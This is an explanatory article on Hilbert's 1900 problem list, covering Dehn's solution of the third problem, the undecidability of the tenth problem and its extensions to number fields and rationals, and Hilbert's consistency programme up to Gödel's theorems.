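# Hilbert's problems and other mathematical problem lists as stepping stones, with lessons for AI alignment

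## Hilbert's 1900 lecture and the idea of a problem list

Hilbert's problems are twenty-three problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900, after presenting ten of them in a lecture in Paris. They cover the foundations of mathematics, number theory, geometry, algebra and analysis. They are the best-known example of a problem list, which is a published set of open problems offered as worth a field's effort. The mathematician Stephen Smale drew up another list in 1998, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced seven problems with a prize of $1 million for each. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have also written lists. People who write such lists usually want more than the answers. Hilbert, for example, hoped that discussing his problems would advance mathematics as a whole.

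### The lecture in Paris

The second International Congress of Mathematicians ran from 6 to 12 August 1900, alongside the World's Fair. The organisers expected about 1,000 people but 250 came, according to the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert’s 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026). Hilbert was 38 and taught at Göttingen, then the leading mathematics department in the world. Grattan-Guinness writes in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert’s Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (2000) that Hilbert had asked his friends Hermann Minkowski and Adolf Hurwitz for their opinions during the preceding winter and spring, but apparently put off writing the lecture until May or June, too late for the congress programme.

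Hilbert spoke at the Sorbonne on the morning of 8 August, in the section for bibliography and history rather than in a plenary session. The audience had a French translation of his text, and he had time to go through only ten problems. Charlotte Angas Scott, who covered the congress for the American Mathematical Society, called the discussion afterwards "desultory". Grattan-Guinness records that Giuseppe Peano said colleagues of his had already more or less solved the second problem, on the consistency of arithmetic, and that Rudolf Mehmke made a point about numerical methods that was relevant to the thirteenth.

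The printed version was better received than the talk. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences published all twenty-three problems, a journal reprinted them in 1901 with three additions, and French and English translations followed in 1902. By then the organisers had changed their view of the lecture and placed it with the plenary lectures in the proceedings because of its importance, according to *1900 ICM*, a page in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive. Georg Wallenberg, who reviewed it for the main reviewing journal of the time, listed the problems by title but left out three.

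### What Hilbert asked of a problem

Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* (1900) opens with several pages on what problems are for and how to recognise a good one. Hilbert wanted a problem to be clear, because clear things attract people and complicated things repel them. He cited an old French mathematician's remark that a theory is complete only when one can explain it to the first person one meets in the street, and he demanded this even more of a problem. He also wanted a problem to be difficult, but not so inaccessible that all effort is wasted. Finally, he wanted it to be "a guide post on the mazy paths to hidden truths", meaning that it should lead to something beyond its own solution.

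One of Hilbert's examples was Johann Bernoulli's challenge to other mathematicians in the 1690s to find the curve down which a body slides from one point to another in the shortest time. Hilbert traced the calculus of variations, the study of curves and functions that make some quantity as small or as large as possible, to this puzzle and others like it. Another example, the problem of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, implies that a problem can be useful while it remains unsolved. Hilbert credited Henri Poincaré only with coming nearer to a solution, but the attempt produced methods that astronomers were using by 1900.

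A reader can judge a problem's clarity when it appears, but Hilbert conceded that its value as a guide post is difficult and often impossible to judge in advance, because that value depends on what science eventually gains from the problem. He set a stricter standard for solutions, which had to establish their results in a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses.

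Hilbert also believed that every definite mathematical problem can be settled, either by an answer or by a proof that the thing sought is impossible. The Greeks had shown that no ratio of whole numbers equals the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, and later mathematicians had shown that no formula built from roots solves the general equation of the fifth degree. Hilbert regarded such results as fully satisfactory, although the people who first posed the questions had hoped for something else. He also gave the example of perpetual motion machines in physics. After long failure to build one, physicists asked what must be true of the forces of nature if no such machine can exist, and this question led them to the conservation of energy.

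Hilbert admitted that nobody had proved his conviction that every definite mathematical problem can be settled. He valued it as an incentive to work, and summed it up by saying that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*, Latin for "we shall not know". His gravestone bears a later version, "We must know. We shall know." But by no means all of his twenty-three problems are definite.

### A question, a programme and an encouragement

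Hilbert's third problem is sharply posed, meaning that it is stated so exactly that experts would agree on what counts as a solution. Euclid proved that two triangular pyramids (tetrahedra) of equal height have volumes in the same ratio as their bases, but his proof uses the method of exhaustion, which cuts a solid into ever smaller pieces without end. Carl Friedrich Gauss regretted this in letters to his friend Christian Gerling, because areas in the plane don't require an infinite process. Hilbert suspected that volumes do. He asked for two tetrahedra of equal base and equal height such that nobody can cut one into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into the other, even after adding matching pieces to both.

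Hilbert's student Max Dehn solved the third problem within months. According to MacTutor's *Max Wilhelm Dehn*, he submitted the result to the University of Münster before the end of 1900 as his thesis for the Habilitation, the qualification for university teaching. Hilbert added a note about the solution to his text. Dehn may not have been the first to solve the problem. The encyclopaedia article *Hilbert's third problem*, citing a 2018 paper by Danuta Ciesielska and Krzysztof Ciesielski, credits the Polish scholar Ludwik Birkenmajer with an earlier, unpublished solution.

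Dehn's idea was to find a quantity that cutting leaves unchanged but that differs between two solids of the same volume. *Delian Metamorphoses* gives the cube and the regular tetrahedron as his pair. In a later and simpler form the argument runs as follows. Along each edge of a solid, two faces meet at some angle. Choose a rule *f* that assigns a number to every angle, respects addition, so that *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), and gives 180° the value 0. Multiply the length of each edge by the value of its angle, and add up the results:

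*D* = *ℓ*₁*f*(*θ*₁) + *ℓ*₂*f*(*θ*₂) + …

Cutting the solid into pieces does not change the total *D*. A cut along an edge splits the angle there into two angles that add up to the original, and a cut across an edge splits its length in the same way. A cut also creates new edges, but the angles around each new edge add up to 180° or 360°, so together they contribute nothing.

Consider two tetrahedra of height 1 whose base is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1. The first has its tip directly above a 45° corner of the base. Its faces meet at angles of 45°, 60° or 90°, and *f* gives each of these the value 0 (twice *f*(90°), for example, is *f*(180°), which is 0), so *D* = 0. The second has its tip above the right-angled corner. It has three edges of length √2 where the faces meet at about 54.7°. This angle is not a rational multiple of 180°, so we can choose an *f* that gives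 it the value 1, and then *D* = 3√2. The tetrahedra have equal volumes but different values of *D*, so neither can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into the other. Adding matching pieces to both does not help, because it changes both values of *D* by the same amount.

In the sixth problem, which he read aloud in Paris, Hilbert asked mathematicians to give physics the kind of axioms that geometry has, beginning with probability and mechanics. The printed text mentions specific tasks, including deriving the laws of continuous matter mathematically from the motion of atoms. Mathematicians can complete a task like that, but no single result can settle the whole problem, because it is a research programme that grows whenever physicists produce a new theory.

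The twenty-third problem, "Further development of the methods of the calculus of variations", is looser still and has no end point. Hilbert explained that he had so far chosen definite and special problems because these attract people most and often have the most lasting influence, but that he wanted to close with a general one to draw attention to a subject he thought undervalued. He blamed the neglect partly on a lack of reliable modern textbooks.

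Grattan-Guinness asks why Hilbert did not also urge the further development of every other branch of mathematics. He thinks Hilbert had not considered carefully what a problem is, and so mixed problems proper with research programmes and examinations of foundations. The historian Jeremy Gray told the Simons Foundation that if he were Hilbert's lawyer, he would plead that the problems are "vague for a purpose", to leave mathematicians room for interpretation. This defence is fair for the sixth problem, since Hilbert could not have specified axioms for theories that did not yet exist. It is weaker for the twenty-third, which gives a reader little to start on. *Dissections of Polyhedra and Hilbert's third problem* classes most of the list as general programmes and treats the third problem as unusual because it calls for a single counterexample.

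### How many of the problems are solved

Hilbert's problems differ so much in kind that any count of the solved ones involves judgement. The Simons Foundation's review *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (June 2026) gives each problem one of five labels. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed, was still open at that time. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof, and the communities around the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

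| Label | Problems, June 2026 | Count, June 2026 | Count with the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | 7 | 7 |
| Resolved for some cases | 5, 6, 11, 13, 22 | 5 | 6 |
| It's complicated | 1, 2, 9, 15, 19, 20, 23 | 7 | 7 |
| Unresolved | 8, 12, 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Too vague | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The proof moves the eighth problem to "Resolved for some cases" rather than "Resolved" because Hilbert included more in it than the Riemann hypothesis. He also asked whether every even number is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's problem) and whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and nobody appears to have announced a proof of either. Several other problems also contain more than one question. Hilbert discussed Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem in his preamble without numbering them, so Grattan-Guinness asks whether there are really twenty-five problems.

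A problem can also be wrongly labelled as solved. Mathematicians accepted Josip Plemelj's 1908 solution of the twenty-first problem until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990. The problem asked for a proof that certain differential equations always exist, and they do not always exist. Hilbert's broad notion of a settlement matters a good deal for his own list, because four of the seven resolved problems (the third, tenth, fourteenth and twenty-first) ended in a negative answer. He had expected one only for the third.

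### Stepping stones and substitutes

A stepping stone is a problem that people work on because its solution should help towards a larger goal. That goal is the understanding or capability that someone hoped to gain by posing the problem, and a count of solved problems leaves it out. Hilbert's third problem, for example, came from Gauss's wish to know whether a theory of volume can do without infinite processes.

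Mathematicians had answered the two-dimensional version of Gauss's question long before 1900. If two polygons have equal areas, one can always cut the first into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into the second. Bolyai proved this in 1832 and Gerwien, independently, a year later, according to the lecture notes *MATH 348 lecture 42*. One method is to cut a polygon into triangles, turn each triangle into a rectangle, recut the rectangles until all have width 1, and stack them into a single rectangle whose height equals the polygon's area. Two polygons of equal area produce the same rectangle, so one can cut and reassemble the first polygon into that rectangle, and then the rectangle into the second polygon.

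The question about polygons is a toy problem for the question about volume, meaning a simplified version that keeps some features and drops others. It keeps the cutting and reassembling but drops the edges where faces meet, and with them the angles on which Dehn's argument depends. If a geometer of the 1830s had correctly proved the theorem about polygons and then claimed, falsely, that finitely many cuts are also enough for solids, that would have been problem substitution, which means solving an easier problem near the intended one and treating the result as an answer to the intended one.

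It would be reasonable to start with the plane. Hilbert thought that when mathematicians fail to solve a problem, it is perhaps in most cases because they have not fully solved a simpler one, and he called the search for such problems one of the most important levers in mathematics. But he said mathematicians should solve these simpler problems with concepts "capable of generalization". The method for polygons fails this condition because finitely many cuts cannot, in general, turn a tetrahedron into a box. The plane theorem was still useful, because it gave Gauss and Hilbert the contrast with solids that led to the third problem.

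Hilbert's third problem was so close to the larger goal behind it that Dehn's proof dealt with both. Usually the gap between a listed problem and its goal is wider. A mathematician may solve the problem with a trick that is of no use elsewhere, or fail to solve it but, like Poincaré, develop methods that others need. As Hilbert admitted, the author of a list can seldom tell beforehand which of these will happen, so the evidence about when work on a listed problem serves the larger goal has to come from what became of particular problems.

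## The tenth problem and the theory of what can be computed

Hilbert's tenth problem is about Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with integer coefficients to be solved in whole numbers. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 5 has the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 2, while *x*² + *y*² = 3 has none. Hilbert asked for a procedure that determines, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. The problem takes up only a few lines of the printed text, and he did not read it aloud in Paris.

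Half of such a procedure is easy to find. One can try every combination of whole numbers in turn, which will eventually find a solution if the equation has one. If it has none, the search never ends, so one never learns that there is no solution. Mathematicians know how to limit the search in special cases. If *x*² + *y*² = 3, for example, then *x* and *y* must each be −1, 0 or 1, which leaves nine combinations to check. Hilbert wanted a method that works for every equation.

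### The definition of a procedure

If someone had found the procedure Hilbert wanted, other mathematicians could have checked it without a general definition of "procedure". A proof that no such procedure exists has to cover every possible procedure, and nobody knew how to do that in 1900. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently supplied the necessary definitions in 1936, while working on a different problem, the decision problem or *Entscheidungsproblem*, which Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in 1928. Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a procedure that determines whether a given statement of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is") is true under every interpretation of its symbols.

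Turing defined a procedure, or algorithm, using an imaginary device now known as a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a finite number of internal states and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads one square, and the table specifies what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing argued that such a machine can carry out any calculation that a person can do with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. Church's definition looked different, but Turing showed that both define the same class of computable functions. This agreement is one of the main reasons mathematicians accept the definition.

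Turing then proved that there are questions no machine can answer. The standard example today is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Suppose a program *H* always answered this correctly. Then one could write a program *D* that takes the text of any program *p* and uses *H* to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text. *D* runs for ever if *p* stops, and stops if *p* runs for ever. When *D* is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, so *H* cannot exist. For any machine, one can also write a logical statement that is true under every interpretation if and only if the machine halts. A procedure for the decision problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

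Church and Turing defined computability in 1936 to answer the decision problem, which was posed in 1928. Popular accounts that credit the tenth problem with creating the theory of computation don't fit this history. The decision problem was also broader than the tenth problem. If a Diophantine equation has a solution, one can prove this from a few simple axioms of arithmetic by substituting the numbers and calculating. If it has no solution, no such proof exists, because the axioms are true. A procedure for the decision problem would therefore have solved the tenth problem too. But the negative answer of 1936 left the tenth problem open, because Diophantine equations are a narrow class of statements and might have had a procedure of their own.

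The tenth problem became a test of how far the new theory reached. In 1944 the logician Emil Post wrote that it "begs for an unsolvability proof". Another problem from outside logic got such a proof first, when Post and Andrei Markov independently showed in 1947 that no algorithm solves the word problem for semigroups. This is the algebraic problem of deciding whether given rules can turn two strings of symbols into each other. It already involves manipulating symbols step by step, as a machine does, whereas it was much less obvious that ordinary polynomial equations could imitate a computation.

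### Listable and Diophantine sets

The proof compares two kinds of sets of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A set is listable if some algorithm prints exactly its members, in any order and possibly with repetitions. A set is decidable if some algorithm determines, for every natural number, whether that number is in the set. More generally, a class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers every question in it correctly.

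Some listable sets are not decidable. For example, an algorithm can number all programs, run them side by side a few steps at a time, and print each program's number when it halts. This lists every program that halts, but no algorithm can decide whether a given program is on the list, because that would solve the halting problem.

A set is Diophantine if there is a polynomial *P* with integer coefficients such that *a* belongs to the set exactly when the equation

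*P*(*a*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0

has a solution *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ in natural numbers. The composite numbers are an example, because *a* is composite exactly when *a* = (*x* + 2)(*y* + 2) for some natural numbers *x* and *y*. One can combine several equations into one. To require both *P* = 0 and *Q* = 0, write *P*² + *Q*² = 0, and to require at least one of them, write *PQ* = 0.

Every Diophantine set is listable, since a program can try all values of *a* and the unknowns and print *a* whenever the equation holds. Martin Davis, a former student of Post's, conjectured around 1950 that, conversely, every listable set is Diophantine. A proof would immediately settle the tenth problem. For the set of halting programs, there would be a polynomial *P* such that program number *a* halts exactly when *P*(*a*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0 has a solution. An algorithm for Diophantine equations would then solve the halting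 problem.

Hilbert asked about integer solutions rather than natural-number solutions, but this makes no difference. Every natural number is a sum of four squares, so we can replace each unknown *x* by *p*² + *q*² + *r*² + *s*² and look for integers *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*.

### From Davis's normal form to the Fibonacci numbers

Davis came close to his conjecture in his doctoral work. He showed that for every listable set there is a polynomial *P* such that *a* belongs to the set exactly when the following condition holds:

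there is a *y* such that for every *k* ≤ *y* there are *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with *P*(*a*, *k*, *y*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0.

This differs from the definition of a Diophantine set only in the phrase "for every *k* ≤ *y*". The phrase stands for *y* + 1 equations, and because their number changes with *y*, one cannot simply write them out and combine them.

Julia Robinson instead asked which particular relations are Diophantine. She could not show that exponentiation, the relation *z* = *x*ʸ, is Diophantine, but she proved that it would be if there were a single Diophantine relation between two numbers *a* and *b* in which *b* grows roughly exponentially. More exactly, *b* must always be less than *a*ᵃ, and for every exponent *k* there must be a pair with *b* greater than *a*ᵏ.

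Davis and Hilary Putnam then removed the phrase "for every *k* ≤ *y*", but had to allow unknowns in exponents, as in 2ˣ + 7 = *y*². They encoded the *y* + 1 values of each unknown in one very large number, so that dividing it by *y* + 1 different divisors gives those values as remainders. The separate equations then essentially become one condition about divisibility by the product of those divisors. To express the product they needed factorials and binomial coefficients, which Robinson had already obtained from exponentials. For example, the digits of 101⁴ = 104060401, taken in pairs from the right, give the binomial coefficients 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. If *r* is large enough, *n*! is *r*ⁿ divided by the number of ways to choose *n* things from *r*, rounded down.

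Davis and Putnam's 1959 argument had a gap, because it assumed that arbitrarily long sequences of evenly spaced primes exist, which nobody had proved. Robinson found a way to avoid the assumption. In 1961 the three published a proof that every listable set can be defined by an exponential equation, so no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions. Given Robinson's earlier work, finding one Diophantine relation that grew at the right rate would now settle the tenth problem itself.

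The logician Georg Kreisel reviewed the 1961 paper and thought its result probably had no close connection with the tenth problem. He correctly saw that Davis's conjecture would allow all Diophantine problems to be reduced to equations of a fixed degree in a fixed number of unknowns. He found this implausible and took it as evidence against the conjecture, but the conjecture and its consequence both turned out to be true.

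Yuri Matiyasevich, then 22, found the missing relation in January 1970. It uses the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number from the third on is the sum of the two before it. The relation holds when *b* is the Fibonacci number in position 2*a*. From *a* = 2 onwards, *b* is less than *a*ᵃ, and it eventually exceeds any fixed power of *a*, as Robinson's condition requires.

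The Fibonacci numbers in even positions are easy to describe with an equation. They are exactly the values of *y* in the natural-number solutions of *x*² − *xy* − *y*² = 1, such as *x* = 5, *y* = 3. The hard part is connecting a Fibonacci number with its position. Matiyasevich used the fact that if the square of *F*ₙ divides *F*ₘ, then *F*ₙ divides *m*. For example, *F*₄ is 3 and *F*₁₂ is 144, and since 9 divides 144, the position 12 must be a multiple of 3. Facts like this let him determine the position using only polynomial equations.

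This completed the proof that every listable set is Diophantine, known as the Matiyasevich–Robinson–Davis–Putnam theorem, and gave the tenth problem its negative answer. That answer rules out an algorithm that works for all Diophantine equations. Mathematicians may still find out whether a particular equation has a solution by an argument made for that equation, and algorithms for smaller classes are possible. In 1972 Carl Ludwig Siegel gave one for all equations of degree 2. There is none for degree 4, because any Diophantine equation can be turned into a degree 4 equation by adding unknowns. Neither result covers degree 3.

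Robinson's condition is a good example of the simpler problems that Hilbert recommended. It was sharply posed, a solution was sure to count towards the tenth problem, and people could work on it without knowing about Turing machines. The exponential equations served a similar purpose by letting Davis, Putnam and Robinson deal with "for every *k* ≤ *y*" separately from exponentiation, and nothing in their argument had to change after 1970.

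### Primes, universal equations and unprovable facts

The theorem covers any set that a computer can list, so it has consequences that nobody would expect from a study of equations. There is, for instance, a polynomial whose positive values, when one puts in natural numbers, are exactly the primes. An algorithm can list the primes, so some equation *P*(*a*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0 has a solution exactly when *a* is prime. Now consider the polynomial

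*a*(1 − *P*²).

If *P* = 0, its value is the prime *a*. Otherwise *P*² is at least 1, so the value is zero or negative. Putnam devised this trick. In 1976 James Jones, Daihachiro Sato, Hideo Wada and Douglas Wiens wrote out such a polynomial in 26 variables. It doesn't help find primes, because almost all choices of the variables give a negative number.

The theorem also yields universal equations. A single program can run any other program if its input includes that program's number. There is therefore a single polynomial that can define any listable set, depending on the value of one coefficient. Kreisel thought this consequence implausible. The number of unknowns needed is also surprisingly small. Matiyasevich announced that nine natural-number unknowns are enough for undecidability, and Jones published the full proof. With integer unknowns, the best figure was eleven until *Ten unknowns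 for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers* (Sun, 2026) lowered it to ten.

Matiyasevich's result also limits what can be proved. For any consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for elementary arithmetic and whose theorems an algorithm can list, there is a Diophantine equation that has no solution, but the axioms do not prove that it has none. If they proved this for every equation without a solution, an algorithm could decide whether any given equation has a solution by searching at the same time for a solution and for a proof that there is none. One of the two searches would always succeed, but Matiyasevich had shown that no such algorithm exists. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in which the unprovable statement is that an ordinary equation has no solution.

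Some questions on Hilbert's own list can be turned into Diophantine equations. For Goldbach's problem, a program can search the even numbers from 4 onwards and stop if it finds a counterexample. By the theorem, there is an equation that has a solution exactly if this program stops. A positive answer to the tenth problem would therefore have decided Goldbach's problem, at least in principle, which makes the negative answer less surprising in hindsight.

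### Solutions in larger number systems

Hilbert's question can have a different answer for other kinds of numbers. In the complex numbers, every nonconstant polynomial equation has a solution, so the algorithm is trivial. Barry Mazur, a number theorist at Harvard, asked about the number systems between the integers and the complex numbers, "Where is the cutoff?" in Quanta Magazine's *New Proofs Probe the Limits of Mathematical Truth* (2025).

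The rings of integers of number fields are the rings closest to the ordinary integers. A number field consists of the rational numbers, finitely many roots of polynomials, such as √2, and everything one can form from them by arithmetic. Its ring of integers is the part that corresponds to the whole numbers. For √2, these are the numbers *a* + *b*√2 with *a* and *b* whole. Results from the 1980s had given a negative answer for certain number fields. Two papers that appeared within weeks of each other then gave the same answer for all number fields. They are *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (Koymans and Pagano, 2024) and *Rank stability in quadratic extensions and Hilbert's tenth problem* (Alpöge, Bhargava, Ho and colleagues, 2025).

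Both groups use an older strategy of showing that the ordinary integers form a Diophantine set inside the larger ring. One can then take any Diophantine equation and add equations that force each unknown to be an ordinary integer. An algorithm for the larger ring would decide whether the combined equations have a solution, and so would solve the original tenth problem.

The extra equations come from elliptic curves, which are curves of the form *y*² = a cubic in *x*. Two points on such a curve can be added to get a third, so a point *P* has multiples 2*P*, 3*P* and so on. The rank of the curve is the number of independent points whose multiples never repeat. If the rank is positive and is the same over the larger number field as over the smaller one, then some fixed multiple of every new point has its coordinates in the smaller field. An equation about points over the larger field can therefore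 pick out numbers from the smaller one. For any number fixed in advance, one can also choose *P* so that the ratio of a certain coordinate of *kP* to that of *P* differs from *k* by a multiple of that number, which links the points to the integers.

Alpöge and colleagues trace how this idea developed. In the early 2000s, Bjorn Poonen, and independently Gunther Cornelissen, Thanases Pheidas and Karim Zahidi, showed that a suitable curve of rank 1 is enough for a negative answer. Alexandra Shlapentokh later helped reduce the problem to quadratic extensions, which enlarge a field by a single square root. But mathematicians still had to find a suitable curve for every such extension, and before 2024 they could do this only by assuming unproved conjectures.

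Koymans and Pagano start from a curve whose points of order two all have coordinates in the smaller field, and vary it using a number *d*. A calculation called 2-descent gives an upper limit on the rank that depends on the prime factors of *d*. They then use additive combinatorics, the field that studies patterns such as evenly spaced primes, to find a *d* whose factors give the rank they need. Their result covers every infinite ring built from finitely many elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Alpöge and colleagues use abelian varieties, higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. *Inventiones Mathematicae* published their paper in 2026, and the paper by Koymans and Pagano is due to appear in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* in 2027.

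### Rational solutions

None of this settled whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in rational numbers. An algorithm for integers would have given one for rationals, because each rational unknown can be written as a fraction of integers, but the lack of an integer algorithm doesn't rule out a rational one. Robinson had defined the integers among the rationals in 1949, but she used conditions of the form "for every rational number", which a Diophantine definition doesn't allow. In 2016 Jochen Koenigsmann proved that the rationals that are *not* integers form a Diophantine set. A 1992 conjecture of Mazur's implied that the integers themselves do not, which gave serious reason to doubt that the usual strategy could work.

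On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated preprint that claimed a negative answer for the rationals and relied on two other OpenAI preprints. It was part of a batch of results on 372 problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of these came with a complete proof in Lean, and that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. On 5 November, Elliot Glazer released an AI-generated proof that did not depend on OpenAI's papers. Ashay Burungale followed with a shorter proof, written with AI assistance.

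Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, assessed the three proofs on 19 November. As far as they knew, nobody had yet verified OpenAI's proof, and several researchers were still checking Glazer's. They thought it was safe to regard Burungale's as complete. If they are right, the rational case is no longer open, but that conclusion rests on specialists' reading of a very recent preprint.

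Manjul Bhargava has since joined Burungale as co-author. Bhargava and Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, use an elliptic curve on which the relevant points are all multiples of one point *P*₀, and let *nP*₀ stand for the integer *n*. Adding points adds the integers. Multiplication is harder, but since

2*mn* = (*m* + *n*)² − *m*² − *n*²,

it is enough to express by equations that one integer is the square of another. For this they need evenly spaced primes, which Ben Green and Terence Tao proved to exist in any length in 2004. It is the same fact that Davis and Putnam had to assume in 1959.

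This gives a copy of integer arithmetic inside the rationals, which is already enough for undecidability. To define the integers themselves, they take a rational number *q* with denominator *n* and impose conditions that place *q* less than 1/*n* from some integer. If *q* were not an integer, it would be at least 1/*n* from every integer, so *q* must be an integer. The definition also refutes Mazur's conjecture, which held that the rational solutions of any system of equations, together with their limit points among the real numbers, form only finitely many connected pieces. The solutions of the equations in this definition form at least one piece for every integer.

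The basic plan is much older than these proofs. *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?* (Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) credits it to Pheidas, whose 2000 paper described how an elliptic curve of rank 1 and certain divisibility conditions might settle the rational case. He could not complete the argument, and OpenAI's preprint does not cite him. Kozachinskiy and colleagues assume three standard conjectures, which shortens the proof to a few pages and makes it easier to see where the difficult number theory enters.

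The rationals are the smallest number field, and the question is not settled in general for larger ones. Pasten and Vidaux prove a negative answer for every field formed by adding a single square root to the rationals, but they assume a version of the *abc* conjecture for that field. The *abc* conjecture is a statement about the prime factors of three numbers *a* + *b* = *c*. Sun (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields*, claims a proof without this assumption for the fields formed with √2, √3 and √6, and conjectures that the answer is negative for every number field.

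## The consistency programme and what survived its failure

Hilbert's second problem is to prove that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. By "arithmetic" Hilbert meant the theory of the real numbers, which mathematicians now usually call analysis. Solving the problem required an exact definition of a proof, just as solving the tenth required an exact definition of an algorithm. Hilbert did not have a usable definition of a proof in 1900.

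The question came from Hilbert's work on geometry. He had shown that the axioms of geometry are consistent by treating points as pairs of real numbers, so that any contradiction in geometry would produce one in the theory of real numbers. The proof therefore depended on the consistency of that theory, which he wanted to prove directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he sketched a direct proof in 1904, but Henri Poincaré objected that it used mathematical induction in a circular way. Hilbert returned to the subject in 1917. By then Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had published *Principia Mathematica*, which contained a formal language for writing out proofs in full.

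Meanwhile, mathematicians had two reasons to worry about infinite sets. The first was the discovery of paradoxes. Russell showed that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly if it is not, and this contradiction ruined Gottlob Frege's attempt to base arithmetic on logic. The second was L. E. J. Brouwer's criticism that mathematicians had no right to treat an infinite collection as a finished whole. In his view, for example, they may not assert that either every number has some property or some number lacks it, unless they have a way to find out which. Many accepted proofs break this rule. When Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl sided with Brouwer in 1921, Hilbert answered with talks in Hamburg that set out what became known as Hilbert's programme.

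### Proving consistency by finitary means

The programme had two steps. The first was to write mathematics in a formal language, where each statement is a string of symbols and each proof is a list of such strings. Each string in a proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier strings by fixed rules. The second step was to prove, using only methods that do not assume anything infinite, that no such list ends in a contradiction. This seemed possible because even a proof about infinite sets is a finite list of strings.

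Hilbert called these methods finitary. Their basic objects are strings of strokes such as 11 and 111, and one can see directly that joining 11 to 111 gives the same string as joining 111 to 11. For a particular *p*, the statement that there is a prime between *p* + 1 and *p*! + 1 is finitary, because it is short for a finite list of possibilities. A general statement such as 1 + *n* = *n* + 1 is acceptable only as a claim about whatever number *n* one is given. A claim of consistency has this form too, since it means that no list of strings one is given is a derivation of a contradiction.

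A finitary consistency proof would have justified the use of infinite sets even to someone who did not believe in them. Suppose a proof using infinite sets concludes that an equation has no solution in whole numbers, when in fact it has one. Checking that solution by calculation would prove the opposite in the same system, so the system would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, then, its theorems of this kind are true. Hilbert compared infinite sets to imaginary numbers, which also simplify reasoning about ordinary numbers. Weyl asked whether the result was only "the bloodless ghost of analysis", and complained that Hilbert was securing the consistency of analysis rather than its truth.

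*Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) works through the method by which Hilbert hoped to prove consistency. The method replaces "there is" and "for all" with special terms. For a property *A*, the term ε*A* stands for the smallest number with that property, if there is one. Under the axioms for this term, if some number *t* has the property, then ε*A* has it too and is no greater than *t*. Suppose someone has derived the false statement 0 ≠ 0 using only one such term.

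We first replace ε*A* with 0 everywhere. Every line is now about particular numbers, so we can check it by calculation. If all the axioms used are true, every later line is also true, so the last line cannot be 0 ≠ 0. An axiom can now be false only if 0 lacks the property *A* and some number *k* has it. In that case, we search the numbers up to *k* for the smallest one with the property and use it in place of 0. All the axioms are then true, so again the derivation cannot end in 0 ≠ 0.

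When there are several terms, especially nested ones, correcting the value of one can make an axiom about another false, so one has to prove that the corrections eventually stop. Wilhelm Ackermann published a proof for a system of analysis in 1924, but it contained an error. John von Neumann gave a correct proof for a system without induction, and Ackermann then devised a new procedure. At the 1928 congress in Bologna, Hilbert announced that Ackermann and von Neumann had proved number theory consistent, and that only one elementary theorem was still missing from the proof for analysis.

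### Gödel's theorems

Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in Königsberg in September 1930. Von Neumann, who was in the audience, soon wrote to him about a consequence for consistency proofs, now called the second incompleteness theorem, but Gödel had already found it. As in the version of the first theorem that follows from Matiyasevich's result, the theory *T* must be consistent, an algorithm must be able to list its axioms, and it must contain enough elementary arithmetic. The second theorem also requires some induction. *Principia Mathematica*, the usual axioms of set theory and Peano arithmetic (PA) all meet these conditions if they are consistent. PA consists of the basic rules for whole numbers, addition and multiplication, together with induction for every property expressible in its language.

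Gödel's own proof, which does not need Matiyasevich's result, begins by giving every formula and every list of formulas a code number. We can calculate whether the number *x* codes a proof in *T* of the formula with code *y*, so an arithmetical formula, Proof(*x*, *y*), expresses this relation, and statements about proofs can be written as statements about numbers.

Next, Gödel constructed a sentence about itself. Let *B*(*x*) be an arithmetical formula which means that putting the number *x* into the formula with code *x* gives a sentence with no proof in *T*. This formula has its own code, *b*. Let *G* be the sentence *B*(*b*). Putting *b* into the formula with code *b* gives *G* itself, so *G* is true exactly if *G* has no proof in *T*.

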